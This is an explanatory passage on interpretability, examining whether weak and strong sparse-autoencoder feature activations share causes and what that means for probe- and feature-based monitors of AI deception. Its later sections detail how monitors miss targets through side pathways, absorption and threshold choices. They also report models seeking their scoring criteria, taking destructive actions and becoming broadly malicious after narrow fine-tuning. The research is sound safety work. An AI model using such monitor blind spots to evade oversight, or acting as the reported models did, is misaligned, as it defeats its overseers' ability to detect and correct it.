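*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that these regions become more clearly defined with more training and in larger models. The output is very sensitive at the boundaries between regions, so a weak activation could have a large effect if the model's activity is already near one. This might help explain why Noël found such large differences between tokens, although that study didn't test it.

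*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) investigated which parts of GPT-2 Large cause the damping. The researchers gradually changed the model's early activity from that for "The house was big" to that for "The house was in", and recorded the effect on each later layer. The flat regions became flatter from layer to layer. If each of ten layers reduced a small difference by 20%, only about 11% of it would remain. The flat regions disappeared when the researchers held the outputs of the MLP layers fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. For some pairs of texts, the output instead changed at a fairly steady rate.

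Damping by itself doesn't separate noise from meaningful weak activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models treat them differently, by comparing changes along one candidate feature direction with changes along a mixture of two. They modeled the response as depending on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the sizes of the change along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2, a mixture has as much effect as a change of the same total size along a single direction, once sensitivity is taken into account. A higher p means that mixtures have less effect.

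Random directions gave an average p of 2.03. The most active sparse autoencoder features in an early layer of Gemma 2 9B gave 2.28, and directions based on pairs of contrasting prompts gave 2.42. The result for contrasting prompts held up in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The difference is modest. With p at 2.3 and equal sensitivities, an even mixture of two directions must be about 5% larger than a change along one direction to have the same effect. If the formula also holds for 100 directions, the mixture must be about 35% larger. Interference spread over many directions would therefore affect the output somewhat less than a genuine signal of the same size, but a genuine weak activation would be damped too.

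Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p may be higher, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from the correct ones. They also allow for other explanations of the damping, such as a general tendency to return unusual activity to its normal range.

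The output may be more sensitive to small changes in a dictionary's reconstruction than to small changes in the model's own activity. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) did not find the same flat regions, where small changes barely affect the output, around artificial activity built from sparse autoencoder features. The Pythia experiment replaced the model's activity with a dictionary's reconstruction, so it may have overstated how much weak activations matter in the original model.

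Models can also detect meaningless changes to their activity. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the activity for one sentence, or set random parts of that activity to zero. All eight models they tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, could easily report that something had changed and identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Later layers evidently don't erase every meaningless change, at least when it affects a whole sentence.

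## Tracing strong and weak activations back to their causes

To find out whether a feature's strong and weak activations share a mechanism, researchers have to compare the upstream pathways behind them. The tools for this exist, but no published study appears to have sorted a feature's upstream causes by activation strength. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) came closest. It grouped the texts that activate a feature by what caused the activation, but didn't report whether the groups differed in activation strength.

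### Measuring contributions

With transcoders, an earlier feature contributes its activation times a connecting weight to a later feature's score, before the bias is included. For two features at the same token, this weight is d · w, where d is the direction the earlier feature adds to the model's activity and w is the later feature's encoder weight vector. The weight is the same in every text, so if d · w is 2, the earlier feature contributes 6 when its activation is 3 and 2.4 when its activation is 1.2. An attention head's contribution from an earlier token is its attention to that token times a number that measures how well the information it copies lines up with w.

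Ameisen and colleagues chain these contributions into an attribution graph, which runs from the words of a prompt through the active features to the predicted next token. They tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. A graph's estimate of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but errors compounded over later layers. Comparisons of strong and weak activations should therefore be most reliable for causes a layer or two earlier.

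Gradient attribution works without a transcoder. It multiplies each component's activation by the derivative of the feature with respect to that component. The result can be inaccurate near a threshold. Suppose a feature's activation is ReLU(u − 3) and the upstream component u is 4. The derivative is 1, so u gets an attribution of 4, but removing u would lower the feature's activation by only 1. At u = 10, the attribution is 10 and the true effect is 7, so the relative error is much larger for the weak activation. Integrated gradients gives the correct answer in both cases because it uses the average derivative as u rises from zero to its actual value.

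### Patching a strong input into a weak one

In patching, researchers run the model on two texts, copy a component's output from one run into the other, and measure how the feature's activation changes. Ameisen and colleagues use a constrained version, which holds the MLP outputs in the patched layers fixed so that a change can't cause further changes within those layers.

In the lighthouse example from the opening section, components A, B and D supplied all the input behind the strong activation. The table shows how the feature's activation changes when we patch these three components in either direction, assuming nothing else responds to the patch.

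| Weak text | Activation before patching | With A, B and D from the long description | Long description with this text's A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Computer code | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Recipe | 2 | 11.7 | 0 |

Patching the strong values into the weak texts raises the activation in every case, which shows only that the strong pathway could activate the feature there. Patching the weak values into the long description is more informative. The passing mention's values for A, B and D account for all of its activation of 2, so they reproduce that activation in the long description. The values from the code and the recipe leave the feature at zero, so something other than A, B and D must have caused their weak activations.

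### Attribution profiles

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to summarize what a unit does in a given text. A unit's attribution profile lists how much each input word contributed to its activation and how much the unit contributed to the score of each likely next token. *ADAG* then groups units that have similar profiles in the same text. The similarity of two profiles is the harmonic mean of their input similarity and their output similarity, so two units with similar causes (0.9) but different effects (0.1) score only 0.18.

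ADAG doesn't compare the same unit at different strengths, and its input list would have to change before it could. The entries in that list are positions in a text, and the fifth word of a lighthouse description is unrelated to the fifth word of a recipe. To compare across texts, the entries must mean the same thing each time, as earlier features or attention heads would. The output list is easier to adapt because the model chooses from the same vocabulary in every text. It could show whether weak activations promote the same next tokens as strong ones, although ADAG traces only the five highest-scoring tokens by default.

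Profiles could also show whether weak activations depend on more distant text. Arora and colleagues studied neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. They used each neuron's 20 strongest examples, so we don't know whether the same is true of weak activations.

### What the weights can show

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) analyze features without running any text through the model. They multiply a feature's encoder weights by the model's representation of each token to see which tokens should activate the feature. They also multiply the feature's direction by the model's output weights to see which next tokens the feature should promote. A similar calculation shows how the next layer's attention heads would respond to the feature.

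These results can show which sources are possible, but they are the same at every activation strength, so they can't show whether a particular weak activation came from the usual source. In the lighthouse example, the weights would show connections from A, B, C and D, but not that C matters only for computer code.

Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablating each feature on the text that activated it most strongly. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, this changed the predicted token's score more than ablating another active feature did. Running the same test on weakly activating texts would show whether the predicted effect simply shrinks along with the activation.

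Strong connections in the weights can also be irrelevant in practice. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all". Its weights align best with the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On a real prompt, the two largest contributions to it came from the word "all" (8.9) and an earlier feature for the same word (8.0).

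One remedy is to average contributions over many texts, but the result depends on how the texts are weighted. Ameisen and colleagues give more weight to texts where the later feature is strongly active, because small activations are "often polysemantic". Suppose component A alone causes the feature to activate on 100 tokens, contributing 10 on each, and component C alone causes it to activate on 900 other tokens, contributing 1 on each. Ignoring the bias term, C supplies 47% of the total input. Weighting by the feature's activation reduces C's share to 8%, so a list of causes compiled this way mostly describes the strong activations.

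### A test by activation decile

A direct test of whether strong and weak activations share a mechanism could have four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text, sort the feature's active examples into deciles, and draw 100 examples from each.
2. For each example, list the contribution of every earlier feature and attention head to the feature's score before the bias.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between these lists for pairs of examples from the same decile and from different deciles.
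4. Identify the components that supply most of the score in the top decile, ablate them in new examples from every decile, and compare the result with ablating other components of similar size.

Of the three weak texts, the passing mention has a cosine similarity of 1 with the long description in step 3, the code has 0 and the recipe has about 0.23. In step 4, ablating A, B and D removes all of the passing mention's score, none of the code's and 7.5% of the recipe's. The three views imply different results for the weakest decile.

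| View | Similarity among weak examples | Similarity between weak and strong examples | Effect of ablating the strong pathways in weak examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computation with less to work on | High | High | Removes most of the score |
| Mostly noise | Low | Low | Removes little |
| Different jobs in different ranges | High | Low | Removes little |

Real results could be harder to interpret. In the earlier Golden Gate Bridge example, Alcatraz and the other suspension bridge each have a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the Golden Gate Bridge, but only 0.20 with each other. Low similarity among weak examples is therefore not enough to support the noise view if those examples resemble the strong ones.

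Interference from a single neighboring feature could also look like a second function. Repeating the test with a dictionary trained from a different random starting point would help check for this. If the other pathway disappeared, it was probably an artifact of the first dictionary, but if it remained, it could still be interference in the model itself.

Averages could hide a mixture. If half the weak examples were like the passing mention and half like the code, their average similarity with the long description would be 0.5. If every text in a decile drew half its input from C, the average would be about 0.56. These two quite different cases have nearly the same average, so researchers would need to look at the spread of similarities too.

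Weak activations also tend to look less consistent, even when they share a mechanism with the strong ones. Suppose 40 unrelated components each add or subtract 0.3 at random in every text. The similarity would then be about 0.93 between two texts like the long description, about 0.67 between two like the passing mention, and about 0.79 between one of each. The lighthouse pathways contribute in exactly the same proportions in both kinds of text, but the same amount of background lowers the similarity more when the signal is small.

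Dividing the similarity between the deciles by the geometric mean of the similarities within them corrects for this. Here the geometric mean is √(0.93 × 0.67), or 0.79, so the ratio is 1. The ratio would be close to zero if the weak examples all shared a single cause different from that of the strong ones. If the weak examples had almost nothing in common with each other, the numerator and denominator would both be tiny and the ratio would be meaningless, but the low similarity within the weak decile would already be evidence for the noise view.

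Suppressed features would be hard to classify. If A, B and D contribute their full 6, 3 and 1 but another component subtracts 6, the activation is 2 and the cosine similarity with the long description is 0.75. None of the three views describes this case well, because the evidence for a lighthouse has not weakened. Bolik and colleagues also checked, in their adjective experiment, whether each feature that switched off had been active earlier in the model. The same check on weak activations would help separate suppressed features from those that had little input.

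### What could mislead the test

The bias doesn't come from any upstream component, so the comparison should exclude it. Including it as an extra entry of −2 would lower the passing mention's similarity with the long description from 1 to 0.94 and raise the code's from 0 to 0.13. Components that contribute about the same amount to every text cause a similar problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found several early features that appeared among the causes of most activations they examined and were hard to interpret. Subtracting each component's average contribution would keep them from making unrelated texts look alike.

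The bias also means that we should measure how ablations change the score before the bias is added, as well as how they change the activation. In the mixed text from the opening section, A, B and D supply half of a score of 4 and C supplies the rest. Ablating A, B and D leaves a score of 2, which the bias cancels, so the activation falls to zero. Someone who measured only the activation would conclude that it depended entirely on the strong pathways, even though they supplied only half of the score.

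Dictionaries that keep only the highest scores make this worse, because a weakly active feature is often close to the cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that in 74–89% of cases, zeroing one upstream feature changed which features the next layer's dictionary kept. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. The figure was 5% for an ordinary ReLU dictionary. A weak feature could drop out after an ablation because another feature's score rose slightly, even if its own score didn't change.

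Normalization can make an activation weak for reasons unrelated to the feature's concept. Models usually rescale their activity before each layer, which makes the same contributions smaller when the total activity is large. If the total doubles, the long description's contributions of 6, 3 and 1 become 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the activation falls from 8 to 3. The proportions stay the same, so the test would correctly find a shared mechanism, but the weaker activation would not mean that the text contained less evidence of a lighthouse.

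Attention patterns cause a more serious problem because attribution graphs normally hold them fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that it attended to the name because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, component A might contribute 6 on one text and 2.4 on another because an attention head attended less to the word "lighthouse" in the second. The graphs would show the same kind of contribution on both texts, but not why the second was smaller. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features, which should help explain such differences.

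Some of a feature's input can't be traced to a cause, because attribution graphs represent the activity that a dictionary fails to reproduce as error terms with no causes of their own. The error was 21.7% in the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. An error term that contributes 1 to both lighthouse texts supplies 10% of the long description's score but 25% of the passing mention's. The unexplained share could therefore be largest in the weakest decile. Combining all errors into a single entry would also make two activations look similar merely because both have large unexplained shares.

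Finally, a dictionary may describe the model's activity but not its computation. Suppose a model represents color and vehicle type separately, and a dictionary has one feature for red cars and another for red trucks because that takes fewer active features per text. A red truck might weakly activate the red car feature through the color pathway. The test would show that this activation shares part of its mechanism with the feature's strong activations, even though the model never computes "red car" as a unit.

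The causes a dictionary shows can also differ from the real ones. For a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues compared a standard set of transcoders, one per layer, with a version whose features can each write to many later layers. The standard set showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the second version showed only one early step. If the model used this repeated reinforcement for strong activations but not for weak ones, the second version's graph would hide the difference.

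### Features with several sets of causes

Golimblevskaia and colleagues carried out much of the proposed test on transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B. They divided each feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and drew 100 examples, giving rare strong activations a much better chance of selection. A bin with 1,000 times as many examples as another was only about twice as likely to supply each of the 100. For every example, they listed the earlier features and attention heads that contributed unusually strongly. They measured the similarity between two examples as the number of shared contributors divided by the number that appeared in either, and grouped the examples with a clustering algorithm.

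| Layer | Average number of groups per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

Beyond the first layer, many features had more than one set of causes. For example, the activations of one feature in layer 21 fell into three groups. Earlier features for arms, joints and bones supported the first group, features for dashes supported the second, and the third had causes related to medicine and abbreviations. This is clear evidence that one feature can activate through different pathways, but any of the three groups could contain both strong and weak activations.

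The number of groups also depends on the algorithm's settings. The examples for one feature, which responds to colors, often of clothing, formed a single group at one setting. At a stricter setting, the algorithm separated white clothes from green or black containers and left out white flowers and a grey mouse. All these examples shared earlier features for colors and materials, so a researcher could reasonably describe them as having one mechanism or several.

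The method is also poorly suited to detecting noise. It discards contributors that appear in only a small share of a feature's examples, and it ignores contributions that don't stand out. It would probably drop all 40 of the recipe's small contributions. Examples with scattered causes end up outside every group, and features with no groups were most common in layer 12. If the ungrouped examples were concentrated in the weakest bins, that would support the noise view.

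One next step would be to sort the groups into bins by activation strength, which would take little compute. If strong and weak activations have separate pathways, the top and bottom bins would contain different groups, whereas if a feature's pathways are unrelated to strength, every bin would contain the same mix. Golimblevskaia and colleagues needed about five hours on one graphics processor to record the activations and another eight to analyze 1,000 features. Researchers who want to start from scratch can produce attribution graphs for several open models with the public library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

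### When two activations have the same reason

Matching contributions are a practical definition of a shared mechanism, but they may not capture everything we mean when we say two activations occur for the same reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, has tried to define "for the same reason" precisely. It wants to distinguish an AI system's prediction that things will go well from a prediction that someone will tamper with the sensors so that things only look good.

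ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) proposes finding the normal explanation for a pattern on trusted examples, then testing whether that explanation still applies to a new example. For a feature, the strong activations could serve as the trusted examples. The explanation that A, B and D supply the score in the ratio 6:3:1 applies to the passing mention but not to the code.

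ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an example from number theory to show why this might not be enough. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a smaller number a and dividing aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every choice of a, and most other numbers fail for most choices. But a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice.

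The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because it has no repeated prime factors and 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. The number 563 passes because it is prime. A network that ran the test might use the same components in the same way for both numbers. Comparing upstream contributions would then show a shared mechanism, even though the two numbers pass for different mathematical reasons.

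Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but they require extra calculations that the network might never do. ARC knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can distinguish them. But it had no precise definition of "distinct mechanisms", which makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample. It guessed a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

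Practical attempts use cruder measures. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that compare a model's internal activity on new examples with its activity on trusted ones. The models had been trained to behave differently in certain contexts, and the detectors worked well on only some tasks. The research group EleutherAI found that detection on non-arithmetic tasks was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for the older Mistral 7B. The distance between the average activity in the two kinds of context explained much of the variation in detection performance. Such a detector could flag a weak activation because the surrounding text is unusual, even if the feature's causes are the same as usual.

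## Monitors that set a threshold on feature strength

Some AI developers monitor their models by reading their internal activity. At every token, the monitor computes a feature's activation or the model's activity along some other direction. It combines these values into one score for the whole text, often the maximum or the average, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The monitor adds very little computation because the model already produces this activity when it answers the user.

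The monitors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe for live traffic use probes, which are small classifiers trained on labeled examples. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a single direction, like the linear separators in the SuperActivator experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, stresses that an accurate probe shows only that a property can be read from the model's activity, which is a correlation. That may be enough for a monitor, as long as the correlation holds for the texts the monitor will process.

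### From tokens to a single score

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes described below only on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request might appear alongside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
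|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with weights that depend on the activity | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest values anywhere in the prompt | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighboring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 900,000 score zero, the average is only about 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids this, but lets any harmless token cause a false alarm. Another version of the highest-value probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

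The probe in the last row can give more weight to a run of moderate scores than to an isolated high one. In a plain average over ten tokens, one score of 8 and nine of zero give 0.8, while ten scores of 2 give 2. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's monitors, averages over neighboring tokens during training for a similar reason. Even a strong activation can be poor evidence by itself, and without averaging, one token with a misleadingly high score could flag a whole conversation.

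### A worked example

Suppose a monitor uses a feature labeled "deceiving the user" to check a million tokens, and the model is actually deceiving the user on 1,000 of them. The monitor's operators are considering two activation thresholds.

| Threshold | Targets caught | False alarms | Share of targets caught (recall) | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 6 | 30% | 98% |
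| Low | 900 | 2,700 | 90% | 25% |

The band between the two thresholds contains 600 targets and 2,694 other tokens. A token in this band has an 18% chance of being a target, compared with 0.1% for a token chosen at random. As with the Arabic-script feature, a weak activation is useful evidence, though far from proof. Lowering the threshold adds about 4.5 false alarms for each extra target caught, so it is worthwhile if missing a target is worse than 4.5 false alarms.

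The operators can make this calculation without knowing what causes the weak activations, but they need accurate counts. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets reach the feature through a side pathway that never produces a strong activation. All 300 targets above the high threshold must then come from the other 800. If the operators test the monitor only on textbook cases of deception, which all use the main pathway, they will measure a recall of 300/800, or 37.5%, when the true recall is 300/1,000, or 30%.

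Textbook cases still overestimate recall at the low threshold. If the threshold catches 780 of the 800 main-pathway targets and 120 of the other 200, recall measured on textbook cases will be 97.5%, while recall across all 1,000 targets is 90%. Collecting more textbook cases would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

The error can be much larger for a whole conversation. Suppose a conversation contains ten deceptive passages, each with an independent 37.5% chance of passing the high threshold. The monitor has a 99% chance of catching at least one, but it will catch none if all ten use the side pathway. Repeated or clearer evidence should eventually trigger an alarm if strong and weak activations share a mechanism, but if their mechanisms are separate, the monitor could miss the deception however blatant it is.

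### What each view recommends

If weak activations come from the same computation as strong ones, operators should lower the threshold and calibrate the scores by measuring how often a target is present at each strength. An activation between the thresholds would then count as an 18% chance of deception. The calibration should carry over reasonably well to new texts if the same evidence produces the activation there, but the percentages would change if targets became more or less common.

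If weak activations are mostly noise, operators should keep only the strongest activations, as the DebugML summary of the SuperActivator work advises. In the example, this cuts false alarms from 2,700 to six but misses 700 targets. Operators would need another way to find those targets, such as a different feature or a monitor that reads the text.

If different activation ranges have different functions, operators should divide the full range into bands, then label each band and measure its error rates separately. Suppose 2,000 of the 2,694 false alarms in the band come from fiction about liars, and a simple filter removes 90% of those without losing any targets. The band would then contain 894 false alarms and 600 targets, so about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Operators who had only a label based on the strongest examples would have no reason to look for fiction.

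Operators can start choosing between these policies by reading a random sample of tokens from the band. A sample of 200 should contain about 36 targets, enough to see whether they resemble the textbook cases. Tracing the upstream pathways could show whether some of these targets activate the feature through a different mechanism.

Targets below the low threshold are much harder to find. The example has 100 of them among 996,400 tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 tokens has only about a 10% chance of including one.

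### Testing for missed cases

Tian and colleagues avoided this search by having a language model write the test cases. For each feature, they gave it 15 short excerpts, ten of the strongest and five others chosen with a preference for strong activations, and had it write ten new texts like them. They didn't give it a label, so a bad label can't explain low sensitivity.

Eighty-two features had high-scoring labels but were active on at most half of their ten new texts. Some of them may have scored that low by chance, since a feature that responds to 80% of such texts would respond to five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. But 23 of them responded to at most two, and a feature with good sensitivity couldn't plausibly score that low by chance.

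Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.92–0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those of about a million. At a given size, allowing more features to be active per token raised sensitivity. This fits the earlier evidence that strict limits can remove useful weak activations.

These averages are probably optimistic for a monitor. Tian and colleagues counted a feature as active if its activation was above zero, and a monitor with a higher threshold would miss more. They also left out rare features and those that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These two rules excluded 79% of features in the largest dictionaries. Most of the excerpts were top examples, so the new texts resembled clear cases and might never include a target that uses a side pathway.

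### When a more specific feature takes over

A feature can also be inactive on a clear case. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that respond to a word's first letter, because the correct answer is always known. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words starting with S was active on most such words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

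This effect, called absorption, follows from the penalty on activation. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" along perpendicular directions of length 1, each at strength 1, and the penalty is λ per unit of activation. A dictionary with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ on the word "short". If the "short" feature includes both directions, it can reconstruct the same activity alone. The two directions sum to a vector of length √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a dictionary in which the S feature stays off whenever the "short" feature is on.

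Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, more general one, the autoencoder's latent for the general feature failed to activate only when the specific feature was active.

In Gemma, the information about the first letter was still available. The "short" feature's direction lined up with a linear probe for S only about a fifth as well as the main S feature's did. But it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Ablating it strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect once the researchers removed the part of its direction that lined up with the probe.

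None of the three policies for weak activations would catch an absorbed case, because the general feature's activation is zero. Suppose a dictionary has a "deceiving the user" feature and a more specific one for false claims about refunds. The general feature might not activate on any false refund claim, even though its label fits them all. Operators would have to find the specific feature and monitor that too.

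Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary the researchers tested, and they warn that it could make features unreliable for tracking bias or deception. In dictionaries with few active features per token, the first-letter features had few false positives but missed many words. In dictionaries with more active features, the first-letter features missed fewer words but had more false positives. Choosing a dictionary can therefore involve the same kind of trade-off as choosing a threshold, and a monitor's operators can't undo their choice of dictionary later by adjusting the threshold.

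### Features compared with ordinary probes

No dictionary in that study matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. A probe learns directly from the labeled examples, so nothing in its training pushes it to leave out "short". Using several features together should catch some of the words that a single feature misses, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes features competitive with probes.

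They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a classifier on the features of Gemma-2-9B whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that use the model's activity directly. They then tested whether adding the feature-based classifiers to the standard methods improved results when they chose the best method for each task on validation data.

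With plenty of balanced data, a feature-based probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including such probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected features to help more in difficult conditions. However, features gave no consistent advantage with as few as two training examples, with classes that made up only 5% of the data, or with wrong labels on up to half of the examples.

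Features often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in another language. Part of the problem was that the probes relied on irrelevant features. One task was to recognize sentences containing "living room", and the eight features selected for it included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature slightly improved performance on the changed texts.

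In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI took each feature's highest activation across the tokens in a text and trained a classifier on up to 1,000 of these values. On a version of GPT-4o, the classifier was better than a linear probe on the last token's activity at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. It was worse at detecting the sentiment of film reviews, where the last token probably contains most of the relevant information. It also generalized worse than the probe in two of four tests on a different kind of text, such as text in other languages.

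Taking the highest value across tokens helped only with features. A single entry in the model's raw activity usually has no consistent meaning, so its maximum isn't informative. This is an advantage of features for monitoring, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't see it in their main comparison, which used only the last token. When they tested classifiers that used every token, however, improved standard methods matched the features.

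Tillman and Mossing also tried including the low scores that the dictionary normally sets to zero. This made no noticeable difference when they used each feature's highest value, because a low score is rarely the highest. On film reviews, a classifier that used the last token's scores, including the low ones, performed about as well as a linear probe. This isn't strong evidence that weak activations are meaningful, because each score before the cutoff is a weighted sum of the model's activity, so a linear classifier that uses many of these scores is itself a linear probe on that activity.

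Both studies measured performance by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. A good AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold when targets are rare. At the low threshold, three out of four of the deception monitor's alarms are false, yet its AUC is about 0.95, assuming it can't distinguish the 100 lowest-scoring targets from other tokens.

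### How developers choose the threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. They gave a weight of 5 to the share of harmful prompts missed and a weight of 50 to the share of ordinary prompts flagged, because attacks are very rare and they wanted to almost never flag ordinary users. Their work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

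The weights apply to error rates rather than numbers of errors, and this changes which threshold is better. For the deception monitor, the high threshold scores 3.5 (5 × 0.7, with almost no false alarms) and the low one scores about 0.64 (5 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.0027), where lower is better. If each false alarm instead counted as much as ten missed targets, the high threshold would score 760 and the low one 27,100. With only one target per thousand tokens, weighting by rates makes one missed target count as much as about 100 false alarms.

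The harmful prompts in the validation data were all short requests. On new data, the researchers' chosen probe missed 8.6% of short harmful prompts, but 26.3% of conversations that began innocently and became harmful over several turns. Testing only on short prompts would therefore overstate the probe's recall on these conversations. This is a real case of the textbook problem, although the results don't show whether the missed conversations produced weak scores through another pathway, contained less evidence, or produced no useful signal.

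Kramár and colleagues also tested a system with two thresholds. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the higher one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty was large.

This arrangement uses weak scores without assuming they mean the same thing as strong ones. Suppose the deception monitor sends the 3,294 tokens in its middle band, with their surrounding text, to a language model that judges 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets correctly. The system would catch 840 targets with about 275 false alarms, so recall would be 84% and 75% of alarms would be correct. It could also catch targets from the side pathway if their scores reached the band.

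Cunningham and colleagues instead based the threshold on how many false alarms they would accept. They set their main classifier to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A first stage that used less compute could have a much lower threshold because it only decided which conversations needed a closer look, and in one version it passed on about 10% of traffic. Their final system, which uses a linear probe in the first stage and a probe combined with a language model in the second, flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

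Operators can easily check a limit on false alarms because ordinary conversations are plentiful and nearly all harmless. But they still need representative harmful cases to find out how many the monitor misses.

### Sparse autoencoder features as warnings

Anthropic has used sparse autoencoder features to search for misbehavior during training. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists features among the tools Anthropic tried for investigating the model's behavior. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes large-scale monitoring of training transcripts. Anthropic's researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and distress, recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

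Another Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and reviewed the most worrying ones by hand. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria. In another, a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as the model planned to empty files because it had no tool for deleting them.

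A percentile threshold keeps only the strongest activations, as the noise view recommends. It selects which transcripts to read but does not estimate how much misbehavior there is, because 1% of the calibration transcripts exceed it by definition, whether or not any of them contains misbehavior. With 50 independent features, about 40% of similar transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Long transcripts are also more likely to do so than short ones. The discarded groups show that a strong activation can fit a feature's label perfectly and still be a false alarm.

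A strong activation doesn't determine what the model will do, even when the feature concerns the model's own conduct. Features related to breaking rules were often active when Claude Mythos Preview took destructive or overly aggressive actions. But steering with such features, which means adding their directions to the model's activity, made these actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently by drawing attention to the violation. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the model was about to refuse.

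The same investigation used persona vectors, directions that Anthropic finds by comparing a model's activity when it plays different personalities. Activity along the vectors for rigor and systematic thinking fell before destructive actions, and adding these vectors made such actions less likely. A monitor based on them would have to raise an alarm when this activity was unusually weak.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a feature that might give early warning of a change in the model itself. The paper studied models that become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice, for instance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

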